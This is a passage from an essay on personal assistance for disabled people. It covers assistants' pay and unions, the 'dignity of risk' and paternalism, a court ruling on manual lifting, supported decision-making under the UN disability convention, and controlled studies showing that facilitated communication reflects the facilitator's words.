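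A higher wage means fewer hours only if the state refuses to pay for both, and that refusal is a political choice. Assistants have as good a claim to ordinary wage protection as other workers, so a state that saves money by denying it to them is making some of its lowest-paid workers subsidise a public service. Bagenstos also argues, on practical grounds, that disabled people need assistants who stay and allies when legislatures cut Medicaid. Unions are among the few organisations with both the members and the motive to help.

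Some evidence supports the practical argument. The economist Candace Howes (2005) found that the share of new home care workers in San Francisco who stayed for a year rose from 39 to 74 percent as their wages nearly doubled over about four years. This was one county, and other things changed at the same time, including health insurance. But even half that improvement would help an employer a lot if she has to train everyone herself.

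A disabled person could reply that she may lose her hours of help next month, while the political alliance may take ten years to produce any money. American disability law gives her some protection in the meantime, since a state that cuts help so far that people risk going into an institution may be discriminating against them, but she might have to sue. The risk of losing hours is a reason to phase in wage rules as the money arrives and to make exceptions to caps on hours, but not a good reason to exempt assistants permanently.

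Steve Graby's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Personal Assistance: The Challenge of Autonomy* (2018), examines the problem through the experiences of British employers and assistants. Personal assistance gives disabled people autonomy through a job, and jobs generally limit the autonomy of the people who do them. The thesis defends the disabled person's control against a return to "care" while also taking the assistant's interests seriously. As in Bagenstos's argument, much of the problem comes from outside the home. A council decides how much a direct payment is worth, and the disabled person then has to act as a small employer and is held responsible for the wage.

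Both writers are persuasive about pay, but more money would not remove every conflict. An employer who pays $60 an hour can still cancel a shift at short notice or dismiss her assistant over a quarrel. In Stockholm, where public funding was fairly generous, the municipal workers' union still feared that disabled employers would exploit its members. Money can make insecurity easier to bear by funding notice periods and pay for cancelled shifts, but someone has to include these in the terms of the job.

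### Unions, cooperatives and collective agreements

An assistant with one employer has little bargaining power, and the employer often has no money to bargain with. Federal law also excludes people who work in a private home for its residents from the general right to form a union. California dealt with both problems through its public authorities, which act as the employer when workers bargain over pay. In 1999, about 74,000 home care workers in Los Angeles County voted to join the Service Employees International Union.

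Under California's arrangement, the disabled person can choose, supervise and dismiss the assistant. The union negotiates the wage with the body that controls the money, but has no say in whether a disabled person keeps a particular assistant. This division seems right, though it does little for an assistant who has just lost her job.

Unions can affect the choice of assistants in less direct ways. In 2011 voters in Washington State passed a measure, backed by the same union, that required 75 hours of training for most new home care workers. Training may improve pay and safety, but it also delays a new assistant's start and shrinks the pool of applicants, and some of it may teach habits that the employer has to undo. Strikes are a more obvious danger, since a person who needs help getting out of bed can't wait for a settlement. Washington bans strikes by these workers and sends disputes to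 arbitration instead.

The user's control has also weakened the unions. In *Harris v. Quinn* (2014) the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not require personal assistants to pay a fee to a union they didn't want to join. One reason was that disabled users, not the state, hired, supervised and dismissed the assistants.

A cooperative can offer assistants more security because it has other jobs to give them. If a member of a user-run cooperative like STIL no longer wants a particular assistant, the cooperative can look for another member who does. Members keep their right to choose as long as nobody has to accept an assistant whom someone else has turned away. But the members are all on the employers' side, so assistants still need someone to represent them. In a worker-owned cooperative, such as Cooperative Home Care Associates in the Bronx, the workers have a say in their working conditions.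 The disabled person is a customer, and her power to choose or refuse a worker depends on what the cooperative agrees to.

Collective agreements can cover a whole group of employers, including cooperatives, and stop them from competing by paying assistants less. In Sweden, agreements for personal assistants set pay and working time, but they have also allowed jobs that last only as long as the assignment with a particular user. This protects the user's right to end the relationship but leaves the assistant with less security than most Swedish employees.

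A shared fund could make up some of the difference. If a cooperative has 100 users and the scheme adds $10 a week to each user's budget for the fund, it raises $52,000 a year. Four weeks' pay for an assistant on $720 a week is $2,880, so the fund could cover about 18 dismissals a year. A user could dismiss an assistant immediately, and the assistant would have four weeks' pay while looking for other work. The scheme would have to decide what to do about a user who dismissed somebody every month, since charging that user more would again make users pay to dismiss an assistant.

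## Responding to an instruction that looks dangerous

An assistant who could lose her job may find it hard to question an instruction, even one that could get somebody hurt. The independent-living movement holds that she should often follow such an instruction. Its best-known argument for this comes from an essay about people who, at the time, almost nobody expected to direct their own help.

### Perske and the dignity of risk

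*The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972) describes a tour of services for people with learning disabilities in Denmark and Sweden. (The title uses the standard American term of the time.) Robert Perske, who ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, was struck by how much danger the Scandinavian staff tolerated.

A youth club in Stockholm gave disabled young people full membership only once they could find their own way to its clubroom in the city centre. The leaders would take them to an unfamiliar district and expect them to get home alone. In Örebro, Perske watched a nineteen-year-old man with Down's syndrome work a punch press that could have crushed his hand. A foreman nearby taught deaf men working on lathes to watch for signs that a machine was about to break, because they couldn't hear them.

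Perske argued that too much protection damages people's dignity, keeps them from learning and lowers them in the eyes of others. He wrote that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety". In one of his American examples, a ten-year-old boy went missing from an institution in freezing weather, and the two teenage residents who found him had first had to wait for permission to join the search.

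The essay offers anecdotes but no accident figures. Perske guessed that the factory workers stayed safe partly because their foremen expected them to, but that expectation is weak protection for someone working near a punch press. In most of his examples, the staff decided how much risk people should take. Some club leaders pretended they had to leave so that members would have to manage without them.

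The movement kept Perske's phrase, "dignity of risk", but gave the decision to the disabled person. Farrell, writing for a disability-run centre in *Reforming long term care services in New York State*, says disabled people want the dignity of risk, "including the option to fail". People with learning disabilities took up the idea too. In *Dignity of Risk*, Meadours and Gaventa describe how James Meadours decided to leave his group home in 1992 because he wanted to do more of what he liked. But Perske recalled that his ideas were "far from popular" at one institution, according to The Arc, an American disability organisation.

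### The argument in steps

Applied to personal assistance, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults take risks with their own health and safety all the time, without asking permission.
2. Needing help to do something does not make a person less able to decide whether it is worth the risk.
3. So a disabled adult may take any risk that is comparable to one a non-disabled adult may take.
4. Someone who cannot act alone can take the risk only if an assistant helps.
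5. So an assistant should not refuse merely because she thinks the risk is bad for her employer.

Farrell's example is smoking. Non-disabled people may smoke if they want to, but agency staff report disabled clients who do, because the agency treats a cigarette as a breach of the care plan. Perske's example is housing. Some local governments demanded an outside fire escape, special exits and costly alarms if a few people with learning disabilities moved into a two-storey house, but not if a professional moved in with a family of the same size.

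The house shows why the word "comparable" matters. A resident who can't get down the stairs quickly is in more danger from a fire than the professional's children, so some of the extra rules might be fair. But those rules should depend on whether the residents can get out, not on whether they have a diagnosis. Risks can also be comparable when they come from different activities. Adults are allowed to climb mountains, and eating toast may be just as dangerous for one person as mountaineering is for another.

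The move from step 4 to step 5 is harder to defend. A smoker has a right to smoke, but he can't make a friend buy his cigarettes. People in the movement can answer that an assistant, unlike a friend, has taken a job as his arms and legs, and that if every assistant refused, he would have less freedom than his neighbours. This is a good answer to an assistant who refuses for the smoker's own good, but it doesn't justify making her follow an instruction that would hurt her or somebody else.

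### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts interference as paternalistic only if it is done solely for the other person's good. It illustrates the main disagreement about when such interference is justified with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. We can't warn him because we don't share a language.

A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, we must let him. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

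The movement's position is compatible with soft paternalism, which gives an assistant a reason to pause and check but not to overrule. A serious argument for hard paternalism is that people often give too little weight to their own future and, knowing this, might agree in advance to a law that makes them wear seat belts. But an assistant's veto, unlike a seat-belt law, would apply only to people who need assistants, which is the double standard Farrell complains about.

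Even soft paternalism can become oppressive if the checking never stops. Kenofer (2022), in *Revisioning Care Ethics as a Critical Framework*, argues that paternalism is better understood as controlling someone through one's relationship with them. An assistant who always lights her employer's cigarette, but sighs and mentions lung cancer each time, may get the employer to stop smoking in front of her without ever refusing an instruction.

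### What the assistant should do

Suppose Tom, who has cerebral palsy and makes his own decisions, tells his assistant Ana to do something that sounds dangerous. She should first make sure she has understood him, because he may have left something out. For example, "Leave the brake off" sounds dangerous on a slope, but he may mean only for the next two seconds. If he may not know about a risk, she tells him once, plainly. Then she asks whether they could do it more safely. After that, she does what he asked, declines to take part herself, or calls for help.

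If a disabled man's wheelchair is already rolling towards the road, his assistant grabs it first and asks afterwards. If he takes the same risk every week, she should repeat her warning only when something has changed.

Employers and assistants can settle many of these questions in advance. The American Medicaid rule in eCFR's *Risk management* requires plans for self-directed help to include the risks that the person is "willing and able to assume" and how to reduce them. A further paragraph of the rule, in FindLaw's *Risk management*, requires the plan to come from discussion and negotiation with that person.

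### Food that may cause choking

Health Care Organizational Ethics' *Dignity of Risk* (2011) gives the example of a young man with spasticity who may choke on his food but takes great pleasure in his meals. It treats how much risk is acceptable as a question for clinicians and relatives, but for someone like Tom, the question is his to answer.

Tom wants steak on Saturday. His speech therapist has warned him that he could choke or get food into his lungs. He remembers the warning, and tells Ana that he would rather have steak once a week than live on purée. She asks if she can cut it small and sit him upright, and if he would wait until he has swallowed before telling stories. He agrees to the first two requests but not the third. Ana, who has learned how to help someone who is choking, cooks the steak and stays at the table.

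If he does choke, she helps him at once. He accepted the risk of choking, but he didn't agree that she should stand by while it happened.

Some service providers give advice that could lead to a different answer. *Balancing Duty of Care and Dignity of Risk in Disability Support*, from the Australian organisation Interchange, defends people's right to make risky choices but also says that a worker's duty could mean stepping in when there is a serious risk of injury or death. Read literally, this would have Ana take the steak away. Stepping in makes more sense when someone has started to choke or doesn't understand the danger than when he has thought about it and still wants to eat the steak.

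### A lift that may injure the assistant

Tom dislikes his hoist and asks Ana to lift him out of the bath by hand. This time the danger is mainly to her back. She can decline without having any opinion about what is good for him, so by the encyclopedia's definition her refusal isn't paternalistic.

*A & Ors, R (on the application of) v East Sussex County Council*, a judgment by Munby (2003) in the English High Court, dealt with a conflict of this kind. Two sisters in their twenties, with profound physical and learning disabilities, lived with their mother and stepfather, who wanted council care workers to lift the sisters by hand in some situations. The council wanted the workers to use equipment. During the case, one sister began to slide through the bottom of a sling on her way into the bath and somebody had to lift her in and out, and six days later she slipped under the water.

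The sisters' barrister argued that workers should lift by hand whenever hoisting caused measurable distress, unless they faced a very high risk of very serious injury. Munby thought this was too much to ask of them. The workers also had rights to safety and dignity, and neither side's rights automatically overrode the other's. "Even the paid rescuer is not required to play the hero," he wrote. He also rejected the idea that people who take risky jobs have accepted the risks, because that reasoning would also justify sending boys up chimneys.

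But he thought the council's adviser had gone too far the other way by accepting manual lifting only where a hoist was impossible or in exceptional emergencies. The law required employers to reduce risk as far as was reasonably practicable, not to eliminate it. He expected hoists to be right for most everyday lifts, but a blanket ban on manual lifting would almost certainly be unlawful. Leaving the sisters stuck in the bath or sitting in their own waste would probably be unlawful too. The council also could not use the lack of a hoist at the pool as a reason to stop taking them swimming.

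Community Care's *Court rules council was wrong to impose total ban on manual lifting* made the outcome sound simpler than it was. The council denied ever having had a total ban, and Munby found its revised policy lawful. The parties still disagreed about how to apply the policy to the two sisters, and he left that to the council.

Munby told employers to look at the pattern of lifting over a whole day, because the risk adds up. To take invented numbers, if each lift has a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring Ana's back, one lift a day gives her about a 2 percent chance of injury over a year, and ten lifts a day give her about a 17 percent chance. So she might reasonably agree to lift Tom at the swimming pool on Tuesdays but insist on the hoist at home. If the hoist fails while he is in the bath, she has to keep him safe and warm, and either lift him or fetch someone to help.

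### Driving that endangers others

Tom also drives a van with hand controls. At a wedding he drinks four glasses of wine, then tells Ana to help him from his wheelchair into the driver's seat. She does this for him every day, and she wouldn't be the one driving.

Ana should refuse. Tom can accept a risk to himself, and he can ask her to accept one to herself, but he can't accept one on behalf of everybody else on the road. The dignity of risk doesn't justify this, because a non-disabled guest may not drive home drunk either. Ana can offer to drive, or call a taxi. If he persuades another guest to help him into the van instead, she should call the police.

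Munby cited European rulings that a person's claim to respect for private life weakens as it comes into contact with other protected interests. He had care workers in mind, but the principle also fits road users. It needs a threshold, though, since even sober driving puts other people at some risk. If Ana is only nervous about hand controls, she has no reason to keep Tom from driving to work.

### Conscience and competence

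An assistant may also decline a task because she thinks it is wrong, as the Catholic assistant did when she found out she was driving her employer to sex workers. Or she may find the task too upsetting to do. If Ana had watched her father choke, for example, she might not want to feed anyone steak.

This can look like paternalism, because in both cases Tom gets no steak from her. But if she tells him early and leaves him free to ask another assistant, she is only declining to take part. If she hides the steak or talks the other assistant out of cooking it, she is trying to control what he eats. If he has nobody else to ask, her refusal works as a veto whatever her reasons, so she should say at the interview what she won't do.

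She should also decline a task she doesn't know how to do safely, at least until someone has taught her. American states regulate which medical tasks a registered nurse may hand over to a care worker in the home. AARP's *Nurse Delegation* lists 22 of these tasks, including tube feeding, catheter care and looking after a ventilator, and scores each state by how many it allows. AARP's *Support for Family Caregivers* gives the national average as 15, though the best state allowed all 22.

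The limits can depend on who employs the worker. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco point out that agency workers may do a narrower range of tasks than workers the disabled person hires directly. Some people might then have to enter an institution just to get a catheter changed.

Farrell, like the members of the Stockholm cooperative, thinks much of this work doesn't need a nurse, and adds that hospitals routinely teach relatives to do it. That seems right for tasks an ordinary person can learn. For the same reason, New Politics urges unions not to defend rules that reserve simple procedures for medical staff. Mistakes in suctioning a breathing tube are more dangerous, which is a reason to insist on training and practice, but not necessarily on a nursing licence.

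### How risk rules restrict people's lives

A talk in the State of Minnesota's *Self-Determination* shows how such rules can arise without anyone meaning to be unkind. The speaker plays a boss who lets someone cross the street alone, but who will be at fault if that person forgets to look both ways and a car hits them. This gives the boss a strong reason not to let anyone cross alone.

Staff describe the same pressure. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, workers in Chinese care homes said they let residents eat or walk alone when they could keep watch. They were more cautious when they expected to be blamed for an accident, and they worried about fines and complaints. In *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025) collected more than 600 surveys from health staff in Nova Scotia.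 Most staff knew little or nothing about the dignity of risk but thought it important to put into practice. They named obstacles including fear of liability, paternalistic attitudes and an excessive focus on safety.

The effects on disabled people can be severe. *Institutional contexts structure wellbeing-relevant psychosocial opportunities in residential disability services*, a national study of Romania, describes locked gates and rules that barred all residents from going out without an escort, including those who didn't need one. For *The risk of good intentions*, a researcher interviewed 24 people with physical disabilities and four parents, who described how professionals' everyday decisions about risk limited their choices.

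England has guidance meant to prevent this, but it is inconsistent. For *Positive risk-taking within social care for adults with physical disabilities*, Field, Nagy and colleagues (2024) asked 106 local authorities for their guidelines. Only 36 replied, and the 21 documents the researchers reviewed differed widely in how they defined and graded risk, so the same bath could presumably be graded differently from one town to the next.

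This evidence explains why the restrictions happen better than it shows how common they are. Much of it comes from institutions and the care of older people. Someone who employs her own assistants probably faces fewer restrictions, but I don't expect them to disappear if an agency or a council still has to approve her plan.

### When "choice" hides neglect

Critics of the dignity of risk worry most that it gives negligent services an excuse. Steven Hoskin, a man with a learning disability who lived in Cornwall, stopped his weekly visits from social services in 2005, and the council accepted this as his choice. People who had moved into his bedsit bullied him and took his money, and in July 2006 they killed him. An official review warned that going along with such a choice can amount to abandonment.

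Hoskin's case is terrible, but it doesn't support hard paternalism. Finding out why he no longer wanted help didn't require forcing it on him. A soft paternalist would have insisted on asking him, in private, whether the decision was really his.

Home-care and nursing-home companies concluded more broadly that disabled people would come to harm without professional supervision. Batavia (1998), in *Prospects for a National Personal Assistance Services Program*, replied that policymakers should compare directed assistance with professional care that can also go wrong, not with perfect care. Both systems have harmed people. New Politics cites a study in which nearly 40 percent of a random sample of disabled people had been robbed by an attendant at least once. It also describes a resident of an Alabama institution who was scalded to death in the bath. In the Arkansas trial, people who could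 hire their own helpers reported less neglect than people who relied on agencies.

Batavia's reply defends the system, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a person in a particular home chose a risk or whether "choice" is an excuse for not helping them. Asking what else the person could have had helps with that. Tom had purée in the fridge but preferred steak, so he made a choice. If a man sleeps in his wheelchair because the council stopped paying for evening help and nobody comes to put him to bed, he hasn't chosen to take a risk with his skin, even if his file says he has. Safety can also be an excuse, as when a worker leaves someone sitting in the bath to protect her own back.

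The hardest cases develop slowly. Suppose Tom stops letting Ana wash him, and after a week he has a sore on his hip. She tells him about the sore and asks what is wrong. He may be sick of the hoist, or in pain, or afraid of one of the other assistants, and each needs a different response. If he understands the danger and still wants to be left alone, she shouldn't wash him by force, but she should keep offering and ask if he will see a nurse. If she begins to doubt that he understands, she needs help from someone else.

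## Assisting a person who cannot direct alone

The direction model relies on Ana being able to ask Tom what he means when she doubts one of his instructions. Roberts, Evans and Ratzka needed physical help, but they had no trouble making decisions or explaining them. The model works less well for an employer who also needs help making or explaining decisions.

An assistant who only waits for clear instructions will be of little use to some disabled people. A man with an intellectual disability may know that he hates his day centre but be unable to compare three alternatives. A woman with dementia may tell her assistant to drive her to an office she retired from twenty years ago. Someone who has never spoken may have firm views about his assistants that nobody has learned to recognise.

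The movement knew that some people cannot direct their assistance alone. STIL's pilot included a young man with Down's syndrome, and some cash schemes let a representative manage the allowance. But a representative may take over the decisions. Supported decision-making is meant to prevent this by helping the person form and express their own decision. In substitute (or surrogate) decision-making, someone else decides, usually a guardian or relative.

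### Article 12 and General Comment No. 1

Article 12 of the UN disability convention recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to give them the support they need to use it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interpreted the article in *General comment No. 1* (2014).

The committee defines legal capacity as the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them. Mental capacity means a person's decision-making skills, which vary between people. Suppose a woman can't work out whether she can afford a flat. Her mental capacity for that decision is limited, but on the committee's reading she keeps her full legal capacity. Her signature on the tenancy agreement counts, and the state must offer to help her understand the agreement before she signs.

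Many legal systems take legal capacity away from people who seem to lack mental capacity, whether because of a diagnosis, a decision that looks bad, or a failed test of whether they can understand and weigh the relevant information. England's Mental Capacity Act relies mainly on such a test. The committee rejects these tests too, because states apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way and because using them means presuming to assess the inner workings of the mind accurately. A state could meet the first objection by testing everybody in the same way. The second objection is more serious, but it also creates a problem for the committee's own proposal.

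If nobody can establish what someone wants, even after significant efforts, the committee wants others to act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia no longer speaks, and her assistant wonders whether to take her to church. Staying home in the warm might be better for her health, but she went every Sunday for sixty years and still hums the hymns, so the best interpretation is probably that she wants to go. The assistant is still presuming to know what is in her mind. The decision is harder if a lifelong vegetarian with dementia starts reaching for other people's bacon, since the committee doesn't explain whether the old preference or the new one should count.

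The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to abolish substitute decision-making, not just to offer support alongside it. Its original definition of a substitute system listed three features: the system removes legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. In 2018 the committee corrected the "and" before the last feature to "or", so any one feature is now enough. The original wording would have let a state keep court-appointed guardians who always followed the person's own wishes, but the corrected wording doesn't.

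### Objections from states and psychiatrists

Several governments had rejected this reading before the committee published it. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Supported and substitute decision making* quotes Australia's declaration that the convention allows substitute decisions when they are necessary, as a last resort and with safeguards. WIPO's *Contracting Parties/Signatories Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Canada* records a similar declaration by Canada, which also added a reservation in case anyone interpreted the article differently. In 2025 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities again asked Canada to withdraw both.

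The text of Article 12 gives the governments a reasonable case. It never mentions substitute decisions, and it requires measures to last for the shortest time possible and an independent body to review them. Such limits make more sense for guardianship than for help that someone has chosen and can end at any time.

Psychiatrists worry about people who refuse treatment during a severe illness. Dufour, Hastings and O'Reilly (2018), in *Canada Should Retain Its Reservation on the United Nation's Convention*, side with the Canadian government. Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, warn that the committee's reading could undermine the rights to health and even to life. Suppose a man becomes convinced that the hospital is poisoning him and refuses food and medicine. Nobody can talk him out of it, and after his last episode he was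 glad that doctors had treated him.

The committee answers that he can plan ahead by writing down, while he is well, what he wants others to do in a crisis and when the plan should take effect. This is a good answer for him, but it doesn't help someone having a first episode. The committee also argues that forced treatment is ineffective and has traumatised many people. The trauma is a strong reason to use force much less, but the committee cites no studies showing that forced treatment is ineffective, and that claim is too sweeping to support a complete ban.

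The committee replies, with good reason, that "last resort" means little if the state has never paid for anything that should be tried first.

### How supported decision-making works

Leila, who has an intellectual disability, needs a new personal assistant and has two applicants, Marta and Joe.

She first chooses who will help her decide. The committee requires that she be able to refuse support or change supporters whenever she likes, and that other people be able to challenge a supporter who ignores her wishes. She would normally ask her sister, but Joe is her sister's boyfriend, so she asks Chris, a friend from work.

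Chris then has to present the options in a way she can use. He arranges for her to spend a morning with each applicant instead of reading out their CVs. Afterwards he puts their photographs on the table and asks which one she wants, or whether she wants to keep looking. He avoids asking, "You liked Marta, didn't you?" because research since the 1980s has found that some people with intellectual disabilities tend to answer yes to such questions, even when they contradict themselves by doing so. He asks again another day, with the positions of the photographs swapped.

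Next he checks what Leila has understood. Marta can't work on Thursdays, when Leila swims, so he asks Leila what would happen on Thursdays if she chose Marta. If Leila thinks she and Marta would still go swimming, he explains it again, perhaps with a calendar. The committee doesn't allow support to depend on passing a capacity test, so Leila keeps the choice even if she answers wrongly.

Leila picks Joe. Chris thinks Joe is unreliable and tells her so once, but she still wants him. Chris writes down who was present, how he offered the choice, what she did and said, and when they will review the decision. He keeps what he observed separate from what he concluded. Another person can check that "she pushed Marta's photo away twice", but "she finds Marta bossy" is a guess unless she told him so.

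Finally, someone should watch for undue influence. The committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of it, but a kind and honest supporter who mistakes his own opinion for Leila's would show none of them.

### What happened in pilot schemes

A disability law centre and a service provider ran an early American pilot in Massachusetts. Nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities chose supporters and signed agreements about the help they wanted. The Human Services Research Institute evaluated the pilot over two years, mainly through interviews. Participants seemed more confident and took more control of their lives, and the evaluators found no sign of abuse by supporters. But the evaluation had no comparison group, and every participant already had people they trusted. *Delivering decision making support to people with cognitive disability* (Bigby,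 Douglas and colleagues, 2017) reviewed Australian pilots, which had trouble finding supporters for isolated people, who are often the most likely to end up with a guardian.

For *I do like the subtle touch* (2009), Williams, Ponting and Ford filmed people with learning disabilities and their personal assistants, and studied how the assistants talked to them. Two of the three researchers had learning disabilities themselves. The research suggests that a pause or a slightly different wording can leave room for someone to disagree, or close it off. Films can show this well, but they can't show whether someone would have made the same choice with another assistant.

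### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication is one case where that question has a clear answer. A helper, called a facilitator, supports the hand or arm of someone with little or no speech while the person points to letters. In the early 1990s, families and teachers who used it saw fluent sentences typed by people they had thought severely disabled. If those people chose the words themselves, this was the best kind of support, because the facilitator only steadied their hand.

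Researchers tested this by controlling what each person could see. In 1993 Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues published a study of 12 autistic people and nine facilitators at a centre in New York State. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website that campaigns against the method, describes the study. The staff believed in the method and expected to prove that it worked. Using a screen, the researchers showed the user and the facilitator the same picture, showed them different pictures, or showed a picture only to the user. The pairs typed the right name only when the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, some answers described the facilitator's picture.

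Critics of such tests argued that a strange room and a screen made people anxious, and that some users had trouble finding an exact word. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, designed a gentler test. They studied all 11 pupils who used the method in two Finnish schools. Staff considered six of the pupils intellectually normal or superior. A speech therapist the pupils knew ran the sessions, usually in her own room. Instead of using a screen, the facilitators closed their eyes or looked at a separate sheet, and the researchers accepted approximate answers.

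| What the facilitator knew | Correct or partly correct answers |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 81 of 100 |
| Not the right answer | 3 of 190 |

The wrong answers reveal even more. In one task, the pupils saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit, while their facilitators saw only the word "sleeps". One pair typed "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". Four answers mentioned a girl, and none mentioned a rabbit. When the therapist turned the paper keyboard face down, two pupils turned it back over. The other pupils' facilitators, whose eyes were shut, kept guiding the pupils' fingers across the blank side.

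Anxiety could explain why a pupil types nothing, but not why he types what somebody else has seen. Poor control of movement doesn't explain it either, since eight of the ten pupils tested could point unaided to every picture the therapist named. Eight of the ten could not find any letter or number.

The method also hid abilities that some pupils had. One girl typed nonsense when a facilitator held her hand, but on her own she correctly wrote that the teddy was eating honey, leaving out only a space. Four pupils sometimes resisted facilitation by force, or by spitting and kicking. This resistance may have been their clearest message, but the adults were paying attention to the typing.

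Mistakes of this kind can do serious harm. In 1992 Betsy Wheaton, a sixteen-year-old autistic girl, seemed to accuse her father and brother of sexual abuse by typing with a facilitator. Howard Shane, a communication specialist, showed pictures to Betsy and the facilitator separately. According to the Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), every object they identified correctly was one the facilitator had seen.

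The facilitators were almost certainly sincere. People can make small movements without noticing them, as they do with a Ouija board. The facilitators in these studies could feel a finger move towards a letter but not that they had moved it.

Defenders of the method have some evidence. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style in facilitated writing, but concedes that style doesn't show who supplied the content. *Perspective*, a defence of the method, argues for presuming that autistic people are competent communicators. That presumption is a good reason to keep looking for ways to understand someone who doesn't speak, but it can't show that a particular sentence is theirs.

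In newer methods, such as the rapid prompting method and spelling to communicate, the helper holds a letter board and doesn't touch the speller, so the old experiments don't settle whether these methods work. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026) found that none of the 5,856 studies that mentioned the methods had adequately tested who the author was, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist who has published eye-tracking evidence in favour of letter boards, thinks the review's criteria were too narrow. Soma Mukhopadhyay, who created the rapid prompting method, told reporters that helpers can steer the answers. She also said that about 15 of the thousands of people she has taught now write or type on their own, which would be the best evidence that their words are theirs.

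KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* reports that a US federal autism panel wants the government to pay for training in assisted spelling. ASHA, the American association of speech and hearing professionals, objects in *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026). It supports letter boards when someone can verify who wrote the message, and it wants federal guidance to keep supported decision-making separate from methods that leave this in doubt. The distinction matters most in hospitals, where a spelled word might count as consent to an operation.

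### Barclay on respect

Critics of substitute decision-making mostly object that it is disrespectful because it treats an adult as childlike or inferior. Barclay (2024) argues in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* that supported decision-making can be disrespectful too.

She starts from a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Groll. Bob, who can make his own medical decisions, refuses a feeding tube. If his surgeon replies, "I have decided you won't have one, because you don't want one," Bob gets what he wants but has a right to be annoyed, since the decision wasn't hers to make. His will should be "structurally decisive", meaning others treat it like an order and set aside their own views about his good. Carl also refuses the tube, but he can't make medical decisions. His surgeon weighs his health against the distress of forcing the tube on him, and decides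 against it. Carl's will is only "substantively decisive", meaning it was the weightiest consideration in a decision someone else made.

In Barclay's view, supported decision-making is structured so that the person's will decides the outcome. She tests this against the case of Rose, a fifty-year-old woman with a cognitive disability whom she knew. Rose had untreated lymphoma, a blood cancer, that made her legs swell painfully. She was terrified of doctors and believed her legs hurt because people kept shooting them. The people around her explained the illness and the treatment many times, but she still refused treatment. They concluded that they had supported her decision and had to respect it, and she died.

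Barclay argues that this expressed too little concern for Rose's life, even if her carers cared about her deeply and acted out of respect. Barclay thinks that actions can have a public meaning that people don't intend, and that in a society that has long neglected people like Rose, setting her welfare aside suggests that her life matters less.

She doesn't conclude that doctors should have forced chemotherapy on Rose. A surrogate might also have let her refuse, because treatment would have terrified her. Even if Rose would have died either way, it would still matter who decided, because a surrogate would have had to keep thinking about her welfare and might have asked whether a nurse she liked could treat the pain at home.

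The danger is that guardians, like the hospital staff Maitland describes, will treat any disagreement with them as a "misunderstanding". Barclay's argument does little to justify this, because it covers only life-threatening choices that a person still badly misunderstands after extensive support. She accepts that most people with cognitive disabilities could make most of their own decisions with the right support, especially if it began early in life.

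Barclay also criticizes a proposal by the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis for people with profound cognitive disabilities. They suggest that a trustee could do some or all of a person's reasoning, as an artificial leg does some of the work of a missing one. This takes the idea of an assistant as "arms and legs" much further. Barclay replies that an artificial leg has no mind of its own and that a runner chooses to put it on. She imagines a man, Ken, who confidently tells everyone what his partner thinks. Even if he means well, he treats his partner's inner life as so simple that he can know all of it.

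Steve, who has a profound intellectual disability, loves eating more than anything but keeps choking, and his doctor recommends a feeding tube. He faces much the same danger as Tom with his steak, but nobody can find out whether he would risk his life for the pleasure of food. Barclay thinks a surrogate should admit this and then decide in Steve's best interests, considering everything people know about his likes and dislikes.

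The committee could answer that its "best interpretation" also leaves room for doubt. In Steve's case, a careful interpreter and surrogate would have much the same evidence and might reach the same decision. But Barclay's surrogate has to take responsibility for the decision, while the interpreter can attribute it to Steve. The facilitators' sincere mistakes are a strong reason to prefer Barclay's approach when the evidence is this weak.

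### Telling support from substitution

A supporter can begin by asking what the person could have done to change the answer. Leila, for example, could have picked up Marta's photograph. If Chris can't think of anything that would have changed his report, he made the decision himself.

The supporter can also write down his own preference before he asks the person for hers. If their preferences match every time over many decisions, he may be steering her, though friends often agree. A second supporter can offer her the same choice without knowing what she chose the first time.

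The picture experiments have an everyday version for people who rely on a helper to communicate. Someone other than the usual helper takes the person out for the afternoon. In the evening the usual helper, who doesn't know where they went, helps the person tell the family about it. One failure proves little, since the person may be tired or not care to discuss it. But if the helper never conveys anything she didn't already know, nobody should rely on her to convey the person's consent to surgery.

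Small choices need less checking. If an assistant holds up two jumpers and misreads her employer's glance, the employer wears the wrong jumper for a day.

The woman with dementia who wants to go to her old office has given a clear instruction, but following it would take her to a building full of strangers. Her assistant could ask what she needs to do there. She may be bored or worried about being late, or she may want to feel useful. The assistant might suggest a drive, or some letters to sort at the kitchen table, and see whether she settles. If ten minutes later she is back at the door with her coat on, the assistant guessed wrong and should try something else.

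## Choosing between care and assistance as the aim

When the assistant gives the woman in the coat the option of sorting letters, she is judging what the woman needs, which is a caregiver's job. Some disabled people plainly need this kind of help. Care ethicists think that everyone needs it at some point in life, and that the movement was wrong to make control the main aim of help.

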